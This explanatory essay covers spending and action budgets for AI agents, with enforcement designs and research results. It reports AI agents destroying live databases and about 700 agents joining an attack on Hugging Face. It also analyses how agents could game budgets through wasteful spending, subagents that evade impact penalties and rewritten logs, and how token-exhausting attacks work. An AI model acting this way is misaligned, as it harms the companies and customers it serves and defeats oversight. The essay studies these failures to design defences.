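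A fixed weekly total discourages the agent from exaggerating how much it needs on any one day. If it claims 500 of its 700 units for the seventh day, it leaves itself about 33 a day for the other six, when it needs 60. The forecast then affects when the agent can use its units, but not how many it gets for the week. The company could instead penalise the agent for requesting units it doesn't use, but the agent would then have a reason to waste them.

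A fixed total has this effect only if the agent expects the company to stick to it. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, analysed firms that could spend more than they earned because someone else, usually the state, would cover the difference. This help might be a subsidy, a tax exemption or an easy loan. The more strongly a firm expects a rescue, the softer its budget constraint and the less it responds to prices.

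The same calculation could apply to an agent. Suppose it can do a small job worth $50 within its cap or start a large one worth $90 that will need more than the cap allows. If the company refuses the extra budget, the large job is worth nothing. An agent that maximizes average value should start the large job whenever it thinks the chance of getting the extra budget is above 50/90, or about 56%. The cap still blocks every purchase beyond the limit, but it no longer discourages the agent from starting work it can't afford.

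Some exceptions are sensible, such as extra computing for an urgent security fix. Kornai wrote in 2014 that the problem develops when people come to expect bailouts, not from single bailouts. So the company could keep a separate emergency reserve with strict conditions, and avoid approving requests so regularly that the cap becomes a formality.

A firm's managers can remember past rescues, and an agent that kept a record of approved requests could also learn to expect rescues. A self-modifying agent might start overspending without such a record. If its update process keeps whichever version scores best, and versions that overspend get more money and so score better, later versions will tend to overspend too.

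### Ratchets and year-end spending

Basing next week's budget on this week's use doesn't rely on anyone's forecast, but it creates another incentive. Economists who studied Soviet planning called it the ratchet effect. When planners raised a factory's target after a good year, its managers learned to hold back output so the next target would stay achievable.

With budgets, the same incentive leads people to spend more. Suppose the agent needs only 460 units in a quiet week, and the company sets the next week's budget at whatever the agent used. If that next week is normal, the agent will be 240 units short. It can avoid this by spending 240 units on pointless work during the quiet week.

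Budgets that expire can cause waste even when nobody fears a future cut. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) studied purchasing by the US federal government, where most agencies lose whatever they haven't spent by the end of the year. An agency that doesn't know what it will need has good reason to hold money back. If the need never comes, it has to spend the money quickly or lose it, even if only poor projects are left.

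To test this, Liebman and Mahoney used records of nearly all federal contracts, along with quality ratings for $130 billion of information technology projects. Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week accounted for almost 9% of annual spending, compared with about 2% if spending were even. An earlier version (2010), covering contracts from 2004 to 2009, found a spike at every major agency. Technology projects bought at the end of the year were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to get a below-average quality score.

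One federal agency could carry over unused money for technology projects, and those projects showed neither a year-end spike in spending nor a drop in quality. This fits the explanation, but a single agency may differ from the others in many ways. In Liebman and Mahoney's model of agency spending, letting money carry over brought gains of up to 13%, and intermediate policies achieved much of that gain.

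Partial carry-over could also suit the coding agent. If the company allows 100 units a day and lets the agent carry over up to 240, the agent can handle its peak on the seventh day but can never use more than 340 in one day. According to an account of the research from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, federal agencies are likely to refuse carry-over unless Congress promises not to take the savings out of their future budgets. So carry-over can fail if the ratchet effect remains.

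These findings are about organisations and apply only partly to AI agents. The ratchet effect requires an agent that gains from a larger budget later, and that either understands how the company sets budgets or comes from an update process that rewards spending. An agent whose only goal is to finish its present task has no reason to protect next week's budget. Agents also don't always use their whole budget. For example, GPT-6 Sol left most of its budget unspent in RSIGym.

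An open-ended agent has a reason to rush through its remaining budget at the end of a period, because it always has something else it could improve and loses nothing by using units that are about to expire. If it has 400 outward actions left on the last evening of the week, it has a reason to use them on anything with even slight value, such as emailing customers about trivial changes. Those emails bring little benefit, but each one could contain a customer's private data.

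### Hormetic alignment

The budgets above put one limit on all computing or all actions. In *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, Henry and colleagues (2025) propose a separate limit for each behaviour an AI system might repeat. They base this on hormesis, in which a small dose does good and a large one does harm. As an example, they cite an analysis of 12 studies in which people who drank up to 600 millilitres of coffee a day had a lower risk of depression, while those who drank more had a higher risk.

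Henry and colleagues' model treats each action as a dose of a drug. Making one paperclip produces a short pleasant response in the person who wanted it, followed by a weaker unpleasant one that fades five times as slowly. The unpleasant response builds up if the actions come too close together for it to fade in between. They call this build-up allostasis, which is closer to McEwen's allostatic load than to Sterling's idea of allostasis as prediction.

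The model uses six equations to describe how the two responses rise and fade. As the production rate increases, the pleasant effect levels off at 1 on the model's scale, while the unpleasant effect can reach 3. The total benefit therefore rises to a peak, which Henry and colleagues call the hormetic apex, and then falls. The production rate at which the total benefit reaches zero is the hormetic limit. The agent should aim for the apex, and the gap between the apex and the limit is its margin for error.

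An agent using the method would search a database of behaviours for one similar to each action it was considering. If it found one, it would use it to estimate the action's apex and limit. Otherwise, it would ask a person. An action with a limit of zero would be forbidden. The method would improve on a plain count of outward actions, which treats them all alike.

Henry and colleagues simulated the responses to paperclip-making in an office of ten people.

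| What the office needs | Apex | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A steady supply | 0.015 a minute, about one an hour | 0.025 a minute, or 1.5 an hour |
| One batch | 5 paperclips | 12 paperclips |

The researchers chose the apexes themselves, then adjusted one setting until the curve peaked in the right place. The simulation therefore shows that the equations can produce a limit somewhere above a chosen target, but not that they can be used to work out how many paperclips an office needs. The exact figures also look doubtful. Putting the published settings into the paper's own formula for steady production gives a small net harm at 0.015 a minute, where there should be a peak.

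These simulations did not include an AI agent. Henry and colleagues suggest trying the method on Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and builds a library of skills. They acknowledge that their assumptions about human emotions still need to be validated, and that the steady-supply version assumes a constant rate of production. Some settings also produce a curve that never falls to zero, so the agent would have no limit.

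The method could limit how many emails an agent sends in an hour, and that limit would ease as time passed. But someone would first have to measure how people respond to the emails, and the agent would have to recognise which of its actions belong to the same behaviour. If the agent counted each slightly different email as a new behaviour, it could send thousands while staying within every limit.

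## How much harm does a budget rule out?

The safety case for a budget rests on a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose an agent takes a series of actions, and action number *i* uses *bᵢ* units of its budget and does *hᵢ* dollars' worth of harm. Let *m* be the most harm that any action can do per unit it uses, so that *hᵢ* ≤ *m* × *bᵢ* every time. If the agent can use at most *B* units altogether, then

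total harm = h₁ + h₂ + … ≤ m × (b₁ + b₂ + …) ≤ m × B

Total harm is at most the budget times the greatest harm per unit. For example, if an unwanted email does at most 10 cents' worth of harm, an agent that can only send emails, and no more than 1,000 of them, can do at most $100 of harm.

The bound holds regardless of the agent's goals or capabilities. But it's useful only if *m* is known and fairly small, and if *B* covers everything the agent uses over the whole period that matters. It also assumes that the harm from several actions is the sum of the harm from each.

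### Runaway bills

The arithmetic works best when the harm is the agent's bill. The company loses at most a dollar for each dollar the agent spends, so *m* is 1 and a $500 cap limits the loss to $500. Several companies and individuals lost far more than that in 2026.

A global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up a bill of about $50,000. No attacker was involved. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant, describes the case. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for a security news site in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retold the story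 in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

The calls averaged about $3.33 each. If they had all cost the same and come at a steady pace, a $500 cap would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, in well under a minute.

But the agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions. A $500 cap would have given it fewer chances to do that, but 150 calls may still be enough to disrupt a transaction. Churchill recommends both a spending ceiling that halts the agent and narrower access, so that the agent can propose a correction but a person or a second check has to apply it.

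InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a similar case from May. An operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, an experimental network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five servers with 48 processors each, then repeatedly reapplied its set-up instructions, which duplicated the equipment. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Amazon eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

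A $500 cap would have prevented about $6,000 of the original charge, provided it took effect at the moment of purchase. (Amazon's budget controls rely on billing data that can be a day old.) But $500 was far more than the job needed, since people who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done it. A cap only rules out losses larger than itself, so a company that caps every job at $500 could still lose $500 on a $5 job.

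A cap's protection also depends on whose spending it covers. In another case that InfoQ describes, a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models at the agency's expense. A cap on the whole account would have limited the loss, but a cap on the agency's own chatbot would not have, because the chatbot didn't incur the charges.

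We know about these cases because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents run up large bills. But they show that a single agent with no bad goal can spend a hundred times the coding agent's weekly allowance within an hour.

### Weekly caps and account balances

A cap of $500 a week lets an agent spend $26,000 in a year. The cap limits the company's loss to $500 only if somebody stops the agent after a week. If the agent runs indefinitely, its total spending has no limit.

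A weekly cap gives the company time to notice a problem. If the company reviews the agent's purchases at the end of every week and can recognise a bad one, it loses at most $500 before it can act. If a problem goes unnoticed for ten weeks, it can lose $5,000. If the cap resets at midnight on Sunday, the agent can also spend $1,000 within a few minutes, half just before the reset and half just after. Applying the cap to any seven days in a row prevents this.

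Some purchases also last longer than a week, so the weekly cap limits how fast the agent accumulates resources but not the total. The company allotted the agent 100 GPU-hours a week. If the agent spends each week's $500 on a second-hand graphics processor, after a year it has 52 of them, which can supply 8,736 GPU-hours a week if somebody else provides the space and electricity.

A company might think it safer to open an account for the agent, pay in $500 once and never add any more. The agent can spend whatever the account holds, including anything it earns. This does limit the company's direct loss, because it can't lose more than the $500 it paid in. But it doesn't limit how much the agent can do. If the agent earns 5% a week and reinvests it all, the balance after a year is

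500 × 1.05⁵² ≈ $6,300

After two years the balance is about $80,000. Few businesses grow at 5% a week for long, but the gap between balance and spending is large even in the first year. If the agent spends its whole balance every week, its purchases over the year add up to about $116,000, compared with the $26,000 the weekly cap would have allowed. The $116,000 matters more to anyone the agent might harm than the company's $500 does.

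A limit on the balance can also fail when the agent earns nothing. Fortune (2026) describes a chief executive named Jenkins who used Claude on his phone to work on a software project over dinner. He paid from a prepaid wallet, which he had set to add $1,000 from his card whenever it ran out. The wallet never needed to hold much money, but nothing limited the number of refills, and he didn't notice the cost until he saw the total.

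To limit what the agent does with money, the company has to cap gross spending, counting every purchase in full without subtracting income or refunds.

### Cheap actions that do great harm

So far the harm has been roughly proportional to the spending. Now suppose the coding agent can run a one-cent command that deletes the customer database, which would cost the company $200,000. Then *m* is at least $20 million of harm per dollar, and a $500 budget gives a bound of $10 billion. The inequality is still true, but it is useless because the company doesn't have $10 billion to lose and the agent can delete the database only once.

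Even a budget of one cent, or of one action, would allow the deletion.

PocketOS lost three months of customer data in nine seconds because of an AI agent, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. Nine seconds on a graphics processor costs half a cent at $2 an hour. Antipov (2026) reported in July, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. A software user, lasertiger, complained in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* of losing more than $10,000 after giving an agent a routine job, though nobody else has confirmed the account.

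The company can reduce *m* instead of *B*. If it keeps a complete copy of the database where the agent can't reach it, and restoring the copy costs $2,000, then deleting the database does a hundredth as much harm. If the company removes the agent's permission to delete the database, the agent can't cause harm that way at all. These measures prevent more of the loss than any spending cap that would still let the agent work. But each deals with only one kind of harm. A backup doesn't help if the agent emails customers' records to a stranger, because the company can't take the email back.

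### Weighting actions by consequence

The company could also base the budget on the harm an action might do, rather than on the resources the action uses. Suppose one point stands for one dollar of possible harm and the agent gets 1,000 points a week.

| Action | Points | Most the agent could do in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Email one customer | 1 | 1,000 |
| Publish a small change to the product | 50 | 20 |
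| Change the price list | 400 | 2 |
| Delete the customer database | 200,000 | 0 |

If no action ever does more than $1 of harm per point, *m* is 1 again and the agent can do at most $1,000 of harm a week. The weighted budget rules out the most dangerous action and limits how often the agent can take the others, but the agent can still choose among them.

The scheme requires somebody to know the weights, which is difficult. Moderate errors are manageable. If every action does at most three times as much harm as its points indicate, the agent can do at most $3,000 of harm a week, and the company can allow for that by reducing the budget. Overlooking a possibility is much worse. For example, an email to one person would use one point even with the whole customer list attached, but it might do $100,000 of harm.

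An action's weight also depends on circumstances. Deleting a test database might count for five points and deleting the live one for 200,000, even though the commands may look almost the same. In the case that Antipov reports, the agent was wrong about which kind of database it was dealing with, so a regulator that relied on the agent's description of the action would have assigned too few points.

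Actions can also be worse together than apart. Deleting only a database's backup does little immediate harm, and deleting only the original does little harm that the company can't undo. Somebody who weighed each command separately might give both a low number, but an agent that runs both destroys the data for good. The inequality fails here because the combined harm is greater than the sum of the separate harms. To fix this, the regulator would have to raise the weight of each deletion once the other had taken place, so it would need to track the state of the database as well as the points.

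Some harm arrives long after the action that caused it. If the agent publishes a billing error that overcharges customers by $1,000 a day, it uses 50 points once, but the harm continues until someone finds the error. The weight would have to include all the harm the change could do before then.

Choosing weights cautiously can stop the agent from working. Suppose a small product change does $50 of harm on average but could do $20,000 in a very bad case. If the company charges for the worst case, the agent can't publish anything on a 1,000-point budget. If it charges for the average, the agent can work, but the budget limits only average harm.

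### Limits on expected cost

Much research on safe learning agents uses averages in this way. It usually starts with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making decisions in sequence. At each step the world is in some state *s*. The agent takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

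A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, adds a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) for each action and a limit *d*. The agent has to find the policy that solves this problem:

maximise E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d

Here Σ sums over the steps in a period such as a week, and E is the expected value, the average over chance outcomes. Many versions also give later steps less weight.

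A common way to solve the problem is to replace the limit with a penalty on cost. The agent maximises the expected value of *r* − λ*c*, and a designer or an algorithm adjusts λ until the expected cost is at most *d*. At the solution, λ is the shadow price of the limit, or how much more reward the agent could expect if *d* rose by one unit. If λ is 3, raising the limit by one dollar would add about three units of expected reward. If the limit isn't binding, λ is zero.

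With *d* set at $500 a week, this limit resembles the company's cap, but it allows rare, large losses that the cap forbids. A policy that costs nothing 99% of the time and $50,000 the other 1% has an expected cost of $500, so it meets the limit. If the agent follows that policy every week and each week is independent, the chance of at least one $50,000 loss in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%.

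The agent may have a reason to gamble like this. Suppose a $50,000 retraining run would bring an enormous reward, and nothing else the agent could buy is worth much. The agent can't choose the run every time without breaking the limit, but it can choose it with a probability of 1%, and that may be the best policy available. In a constrained process, the best policy sometimes has to include a random choice, because mixing an expensive plan with a cheap one lets the agent use the whole permitted average.

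An expected-cost limit still provides some protection. By Markov's inequality, when costs can't be negative, the chance of a cost of *x* or more is at most *d*/*x*. With *d* at $500, the chance of losing $50,000 or more in a week is at most 1%, and the chance of losing $500,000 or more is at most 0.1%. That could be acceptable for a company with many small projects and plenty of cash, but it offers little reassurance to a company that one loss would bankrupt.

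Designers can get the hard cap back by including the remaining budget in the state and removing every action that would exceed it. The limit then holds in every run, not just on average. This is easy with purchases, because the price is known beforehand, but much harder with harm, because the agent often can't know what an action will do until it has done it. A strict limit on harm would forbid an ordinary software update that had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the database.

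A designer could instead require the chance of exceeding $500 to stay below, say, 0.1%. This rule allows the update but doesn't limit how large the rare loss can be.

### Penalties on changes in ability

Attainable utility preservation is a rival approach that doesn't count spending at all. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, called auxiliary goals, which it isn't actually trying to achieve. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's new reward is

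R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

*R* is the reward for the agent's real task, and *n* is the number of auxiliary goals. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing, so each term compares acting with not acting. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so losing an ability counts as much as gaining one. λ sets how heavily the formula penalizes the average change.

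Here is how it might work for the coding agent, with three auxiliary goals and invented scores out of 100.

| Action | Answering questions from the database | Keeping the product running | Doing as many calculations as possible | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Fix a bug | 80 | 61 | 50 | 0.3 |
| Delete the database | 0 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Take over a large group of computers | 80 | 70 | 95 | 18.3 |
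| Email customers' records to a stranger | 80 | 60 | 50 | 0 |

The penalty covers two actions that a spending cap could miss. Deleting the database costs a cent, but it leaves the agent unable to answer questions from the data. Taking over other people's computers might cost nothing, but it makes the agent much more powerful. The penalty's main advantage over a table of weights is that the designers don't have to list either action in advance.

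Turner and his co-authors tested the method in small grid worlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares. In one, the shortest route to the target pushes a crate into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again. With the penalty, the agent took a longer route and left the crate movable. The auxiliary goals were random, so the result didn't depend on anyone choosing goals related to crates. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to larger game worlds, where a single random auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects. The method is harder to apply to business software, because someone has to estimate how each action would change the agent's ability to do tasks it will never attempt, and any error in those estimates carries over into the penalty.

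The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness. The method measures what the agent can do, so it misses harm to people that leaves the agent's abilities unchanged. Emailing the records to a stranger gets no penalty, though it may do more damage than deleting them. The designers could add "keep customers' records secret" as an auxiliary goal, but they would have to foresee the harm, just as they would with weights.

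An agent can also increase its influence without increasing its own abilities. Armstrong (2020) pointed out in *Subagents and Impact Measures* that the agent could build a second agent to do the work. If the second agent acquires the computers and never lets the first one use them, the first agent's scores may hardly change. This is a serious gap for a coding agent, since writing another agent is ordinary software work.

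A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty. If λ is 1, an action with a penalty of 30 is still worth taking when it adds more than 30 to the agent's reward. A spending cap is cruder, but it applies no matter how large the reward is.

### Many agents acting together

Each of the runaway bills came from one agent or one account, so a single cap could have contained it. But companies often run many agents at once, and a limit on each one doesn't limit what they do together. A thousand agents with 1,000 outward actions each can write separately to a million people. If an agent can start copies of itself and each copy gets its own allowance, the company no longer knows what *B* is.

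*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another took part in a joint attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

A company can respond by making all its agents, including copies, share one $500 budget. The original inequality then applies to the whole group, with *B* as the shared amount. But the company has to choose *m* for the group too, because agents working together may be able to do things with $500 that none could do alone. A shared budget also covers only the company's own agents. If a hundred companies each allow their agents $500 a week, agents cooperating across all of them can spend $50,000 a week, and no single company's cap limits that total.

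## How is a budget enforced?

The bound *m* × *B* holds only if the agent really can't use more than *B*. To make sure of that, the company has to put a program between the agent and everything it pays for. This program, often called a gateway, holds the passwords and payment details, so the agent can't buy anything without it. It handles each purchase in five steps:

1. It meters the purchase by working out the most it could cost.
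2. It tries to reserve that amount, so that no other purchase can use the same money.
3. It admits the purchase if the reservation fits within the budget, and refuses it if not.
4. It settles the purchase by recording the actual cost and releasing whatever the agent didn't use.
5. It stops the agent's paid work when the budget has run out.

### Reserving before spending

Checking the balance before each purchase can still allow overspending, because the balance doesn't yet include calls in progress. Suppose the coding agent has spent $495 of its $500, and twenty copies of it each make a $5 call to a model at the same moment. For each call, the gateway correctly calculates that $5 is left and lets the call go ahead, so the total reaches $595.

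If the gateway reserves the money before each call runs, one call takes the last $5 and nothing is left for the other nineteen. The gateway must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, two calls could both pass the check before money was reserved for either.

Khan (2026) reproduced the error in *Token Budgets* with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units. Each call used 23 units. Without reservations, all three calls went ahead in all 30 trials, using 69 units each time. When a lock let only one agent at a time check the budget and reserve units, no trial exceeded the budget. The trials were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the error but don't show how common it is. Khan also catalogued 110 budget problems from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects, and 11 of them show the same pattern.

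Reserving can also block calls that the budget could cover. The locked version let through only one call per trial because it reserved 31 units for each, although two calls would have used 46 of the 60 units. A gateway has to reserve for the worst case because the length of the model's answer isn't known in advance. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Counting the tokens precisely before each call brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds.

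Even a worst-case estimate can be too low. Some models do hidden reasoning, and Khan notes that providers bill for it even though the request's limit on output length doesn't cover it.

When the outcome of a call is clear, the gateway settles it by returning the unspent money to the budget. If it reserved $5 and the call cost $2, it returns $3. If the connection breaks partway through, releasing the money is risky because the provider may still charge for the call, and sending the call again may buy the same thing twice. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running self-modifying agents. The system marks the outcome of such a call as unknown, does not blindly repeat it, and can look for a receipt if the provider offers a way to do so. Until the outcome is clear, the safe course is to keep the whole $5 reserved.

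The gateway can also fail. Anthropic provides one that caps each developer's spending on Claude. Before each request, it looks up the developer's spending in a database, and if the database doesn't respond within two seconds, it lets the request through. Companies can configure it to refuse instead. The default is reasonable for controlling costs because it keeps people working during a fault. Refusing is better for a safety cap, because otherwise anything that disables the database also disables the cap. This gateway also records each request's cost only after the response, so several simultaneous requests could all pass the check.

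### Alerts and hard caps

The software developer Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that alerts are not enough for services that charge by use. If the warning email arrives at midnight, a program can spend thousands of dollars more before its owner wakes up. Willison wants hard caps on by default, with a clearly worded checkbox for customers who would rather accept the charges.

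The main objection is that businesses don't want their products to return errors because of a budget. Willison expects most businesses would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. The objection is stronger when an agent and a live product share one cap, because a runaway agent could use up the money and take the product offline. Separate caps would prevent this.

Customers can easily mistake an alert for a cap. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI setting, described as a monthly project limit above which requests "will be rejected". A user later reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Project limits not being respected*, that a test project had exceeded its $1 limit. OpenAI sent a warning email, but the requests still went through.

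OpenAI now offers spending alerts and hard limits as separate controls. Google Cloud introduced hard caps in July 2026, and AWS, Amazon's cloud service, began offering them to some customers in September. The providers' documentation describes several kinds of spending that these limits may not stop. The table draws on OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the AWS guide to spend limits and Anthropic's *Rate limits*.

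| Provider | What happens at the limit | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests return an error | A small amount of extra use while the limit takes effect |
| Google Cloud | New requests to one chosen service pause | Requests already in progress, and charges for storage and machines that stay on |
| AWS | All of the project's resources stop | Spending in other projects that have no limit |
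| Anthropic | Requests return an error | Some use that a limit on the default workspace doesn't count, including agent sessions that Anthropic hosts |

Anthropic's limit for the whole organisation does cover those sessions. Google Cloud advises customers to set their cap slightly below the most they can accept, because enforcement lags behind spending. If somebody lifts the cap, even for one urgent fix, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount, so the company may have no cap for weeks.

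The wording of a cap can also mislead. In Anthropic's gateway, a cap on a group applies to each member separately, so a $500 monthly cap on a team of ten permits $5,000 a month in total.

### GuardrailLoop

A provider's cap limits what a self-improving system spends, but the system might still change its goal or the test of whether it has improved. In *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, Ma and Wu (2026) tried keeping the goal, the test and the budget all fixed. Their system, GuardrailLoop, runs a simulated project that trains a robot to fold shirts. In each round, it chooses tasks, prepares data, trains and tests the robot's model, and decides whether to stop. If it continues, it can change some of its own settings.

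Before the run, a person writes a policy that sets out the goal, the permitted tasks, the test, the budget and the conditions for releasing the result. GuardrailLoop computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the policy's text, and checks it before every stage.

The planner, the part that proposes improvements, cannot write to the policy. It can only choose improvements from a fixed catalogue, at most two per round. Trusted code then decides how much each improvement changes the settings and keeps them within preset ranges. The settings are seven numbers, including the share of synthetic training data, and one switch that turns on self-checking. The planner can also suggest new agents, but GuardrailLoop only records these suggestions.

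The accounting rule is

settled charges + unfinished charges ≤ budget

GuardrailLoop applies the rule at every entry in its log, including entries made partway through training. It also recalculates what it can afford if the resources change. If *B* is the budget, *H* the charges so far, *e* the amount reserved for testing and *r* the cost of one more training step, the number of further steps is at most

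(*B* − *H* − *e*) / *r*, rounded down

Suppose the budget is 20 GPU-hours, training has used 1 and the test will use 0.2, which leaves 18.8. A 15-minute step on four GPUs uses 1 GPU-hour, so the system can run 18 more steps. If somebody moves the run to eight GPUs and half-hour steps, each step uses 4 GPU-hours and the system can run only 4 more steps.

Ma and Wu tested 40 runs that each crashed and restarted with different resources, and all 40 stayed within 20 GPU-hours. They also ran the system 50 times at each of four budgets, with a target success rate of 95%. Across these 200 runs, the largest excess over the budget was about 10⁻¹⁴ GPU-hours, which is a rounding error.

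| Budget (GPU-hours) | Average use | Robot's average success rate | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.4 | 62% | 0 of 50 |
| 40 | 39.6 | 71% | 0 of 50 |
| 80 | 80.0 | 92% | 0 of 50 |
| 160 | 103.0 | 96% | 50 of 50 |

The 80-hour cap stopped the system before it reached its target. With 160 hours, the system reached the target with part of its budget left. When Ma and Wu kept that budget but turned off the planner's improvements, none of 50 runs reached the target, and all used the full 160 hours. A system can therefore benefit from changing itself while its goal and budget stay fixed. But Ma and Wu had adjusted the simulator so that the permitted changes could reach the target, so we can't infer from the result how often this would happen in real projects.

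They also crashed the system at 24 points, using ten random starting conditions for each. All 240 runs recovered and reached the same result, with the same recorded use, as a run without a crash. In 210 of them, the trace, or record of the steps taken, also matched. In the other 30, the crash came just before the system saved a decision, so it called the planner again. This was harmless because the planner always gives the same answer, but if the repeated step had been sending an email, the customer would have received it twice.

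Better record-keeping alone can't solve this problem. If the system crashes while sending an email, its log looks the same whether or not the email went out, so the system has to risk either sending a duplicate or leaving the customer without an answer. A solution needs support from the email service, which could, for example, accept a unique number with each request and ignore any request whose number it has already received.

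Ma and Wu note that they simulated the computing, so the log's total isn't a real cloud bill, and that after a power cut a real system could repeat work it had paid for but not recorded. They also note that the hashes protect only against partial tampering. GuardrailLoop caught all 70 attempts to corrupt a file or a log entry, but someone with full write access could replace the policy, rewrite the entire log and compute new hashes to match. A self-modifying agent could do the same if the company let it write to those files.

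### Bounded Autonomy

Attackers may try to use up an agent's budget. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against attackers who control something an agent reads, such as a document or an error message. One of the paper's attacks adds as much as half a megabyte of repeated text to a tool's reply. The text uses up part of the budget when the agent first reads it, and again each time the agent includes it in a new request to the model.

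In Chen and colleagues' design, a trusted program called the host divides the task into subtasks before the agent starts, and the agent can't add any. Each subtask receives a token budget only once, after the host has confirmed that any subtasks it depends on are complete. The host confirms this from the business's own records, such as the status of an order, rather than from the agent's report. The agent gets no new budget for retrying or renaming a subtask. Chen and colleagues measured how many tokens subtasks used in ordinary runs and set the budgets near the top of that range.

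Every call goes through a gateway, which reserves the maximum cost, makes the call, settles it and checks the result before giving it to the agent. At every moment, the gateway's accounts must satisfy this equation:

total cap = spent + reserved for calls in progress + left in subtask budgets + not yet allocated + left for recovery

The last amount is a recovery pool containing 10% of the tokens. If a subtask exhausts its budget or gets stuck in a loop, the host freezes it and may try again with a fresh context containing only confirmed information. These retries use tokens from the pool, which allows at most three per run and never refills, so an attacker can't get more tokens by causing more failures.

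The researchers tested the design on 127 tasks, mostly customer service for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. They compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but no budgets. These are the results for the model Qwen3.8-Flash, with each attack at its strongest.

| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | Tokens per task with budgets | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
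| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Long messages added after up to four tool calls | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| One very long tool reply | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The budgets saved the most tokens when the attacker used one very long reply. With a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they cut token use under that attack by about 74%. They did much less against false errors, which hadn't raised token use much. Under the repeated long messages, the budgets saved tokens, but the agent completed only 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% without budgets.

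With the recovery pool, the agent completed 58%, 64% and 55% of its tasks under the three attacks, averaged over all attack strengths. Without it, the agent completed only 21%, 23% and 31%. A budget that simply stops the agent limits how much an attacker can make it use, but the attacker can still prevent the work from getting done.

Chen and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the host or bypass the gateway. Their design also suits an open-ended agent less well than a customer service agent, because the host needs a complete list of subtasks before work begins and an open-ended agent keeps finding new ones. They also measured ordinary use separately for each model, so a company might have to repeat the measurements whenever its agent retrained itself.

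### Stopping safely

Stopping an agent abruptly can also do harm. Suppose the coding agent is converting 100,000 customer records to a new format and reaches its cap after converting 60,000. Neither version of the product will work properly until somebody finishes or reverses the conversion, because the old version can't read the converted records and the new version can't read the rest. If the agent was rewriting its own code when it was stopped, it might not be able to start again.

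A stop can also destroy work. Foster points out that ending an agent may discard its unfinished plans and what it has learned. AWS offers an optional control that shuts down the most expensive resources about four days before a project would reach its limit. If one of those resources is capacity reserved for a customised model, AWS deletes both the capacity and the model's weights. An agent that had retrained itself could lose its latest version this way. AWS also permanently deletes a paused project's data if its owner does nothing for 90 days.

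An agent's activity may continue after a stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop commands in common software for running agents. CrewAI has no such command, only limits on time and the number of steps. AutoGen can cancel some tools immediately but lets others finish. A2A, a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks, cancels tasks one at a time and doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. If an agent has started other agents, they can also keep running after it ends.

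Returning the agent to a saved copy, or checkpoint, solves only part of the problem. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reports that recovery failures were common in tests of five systems that save and restore agents. One reason is that restoring an agent doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. If the company restores Monday's copy on Wednesday, customers still have the emails the agent sent on Tuesday. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines rollback as restoring the checkpoint and compensating for each later action, for example by refunding a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found any kind of rollback in only 27, and methods for undoing outside effects were even rarer.

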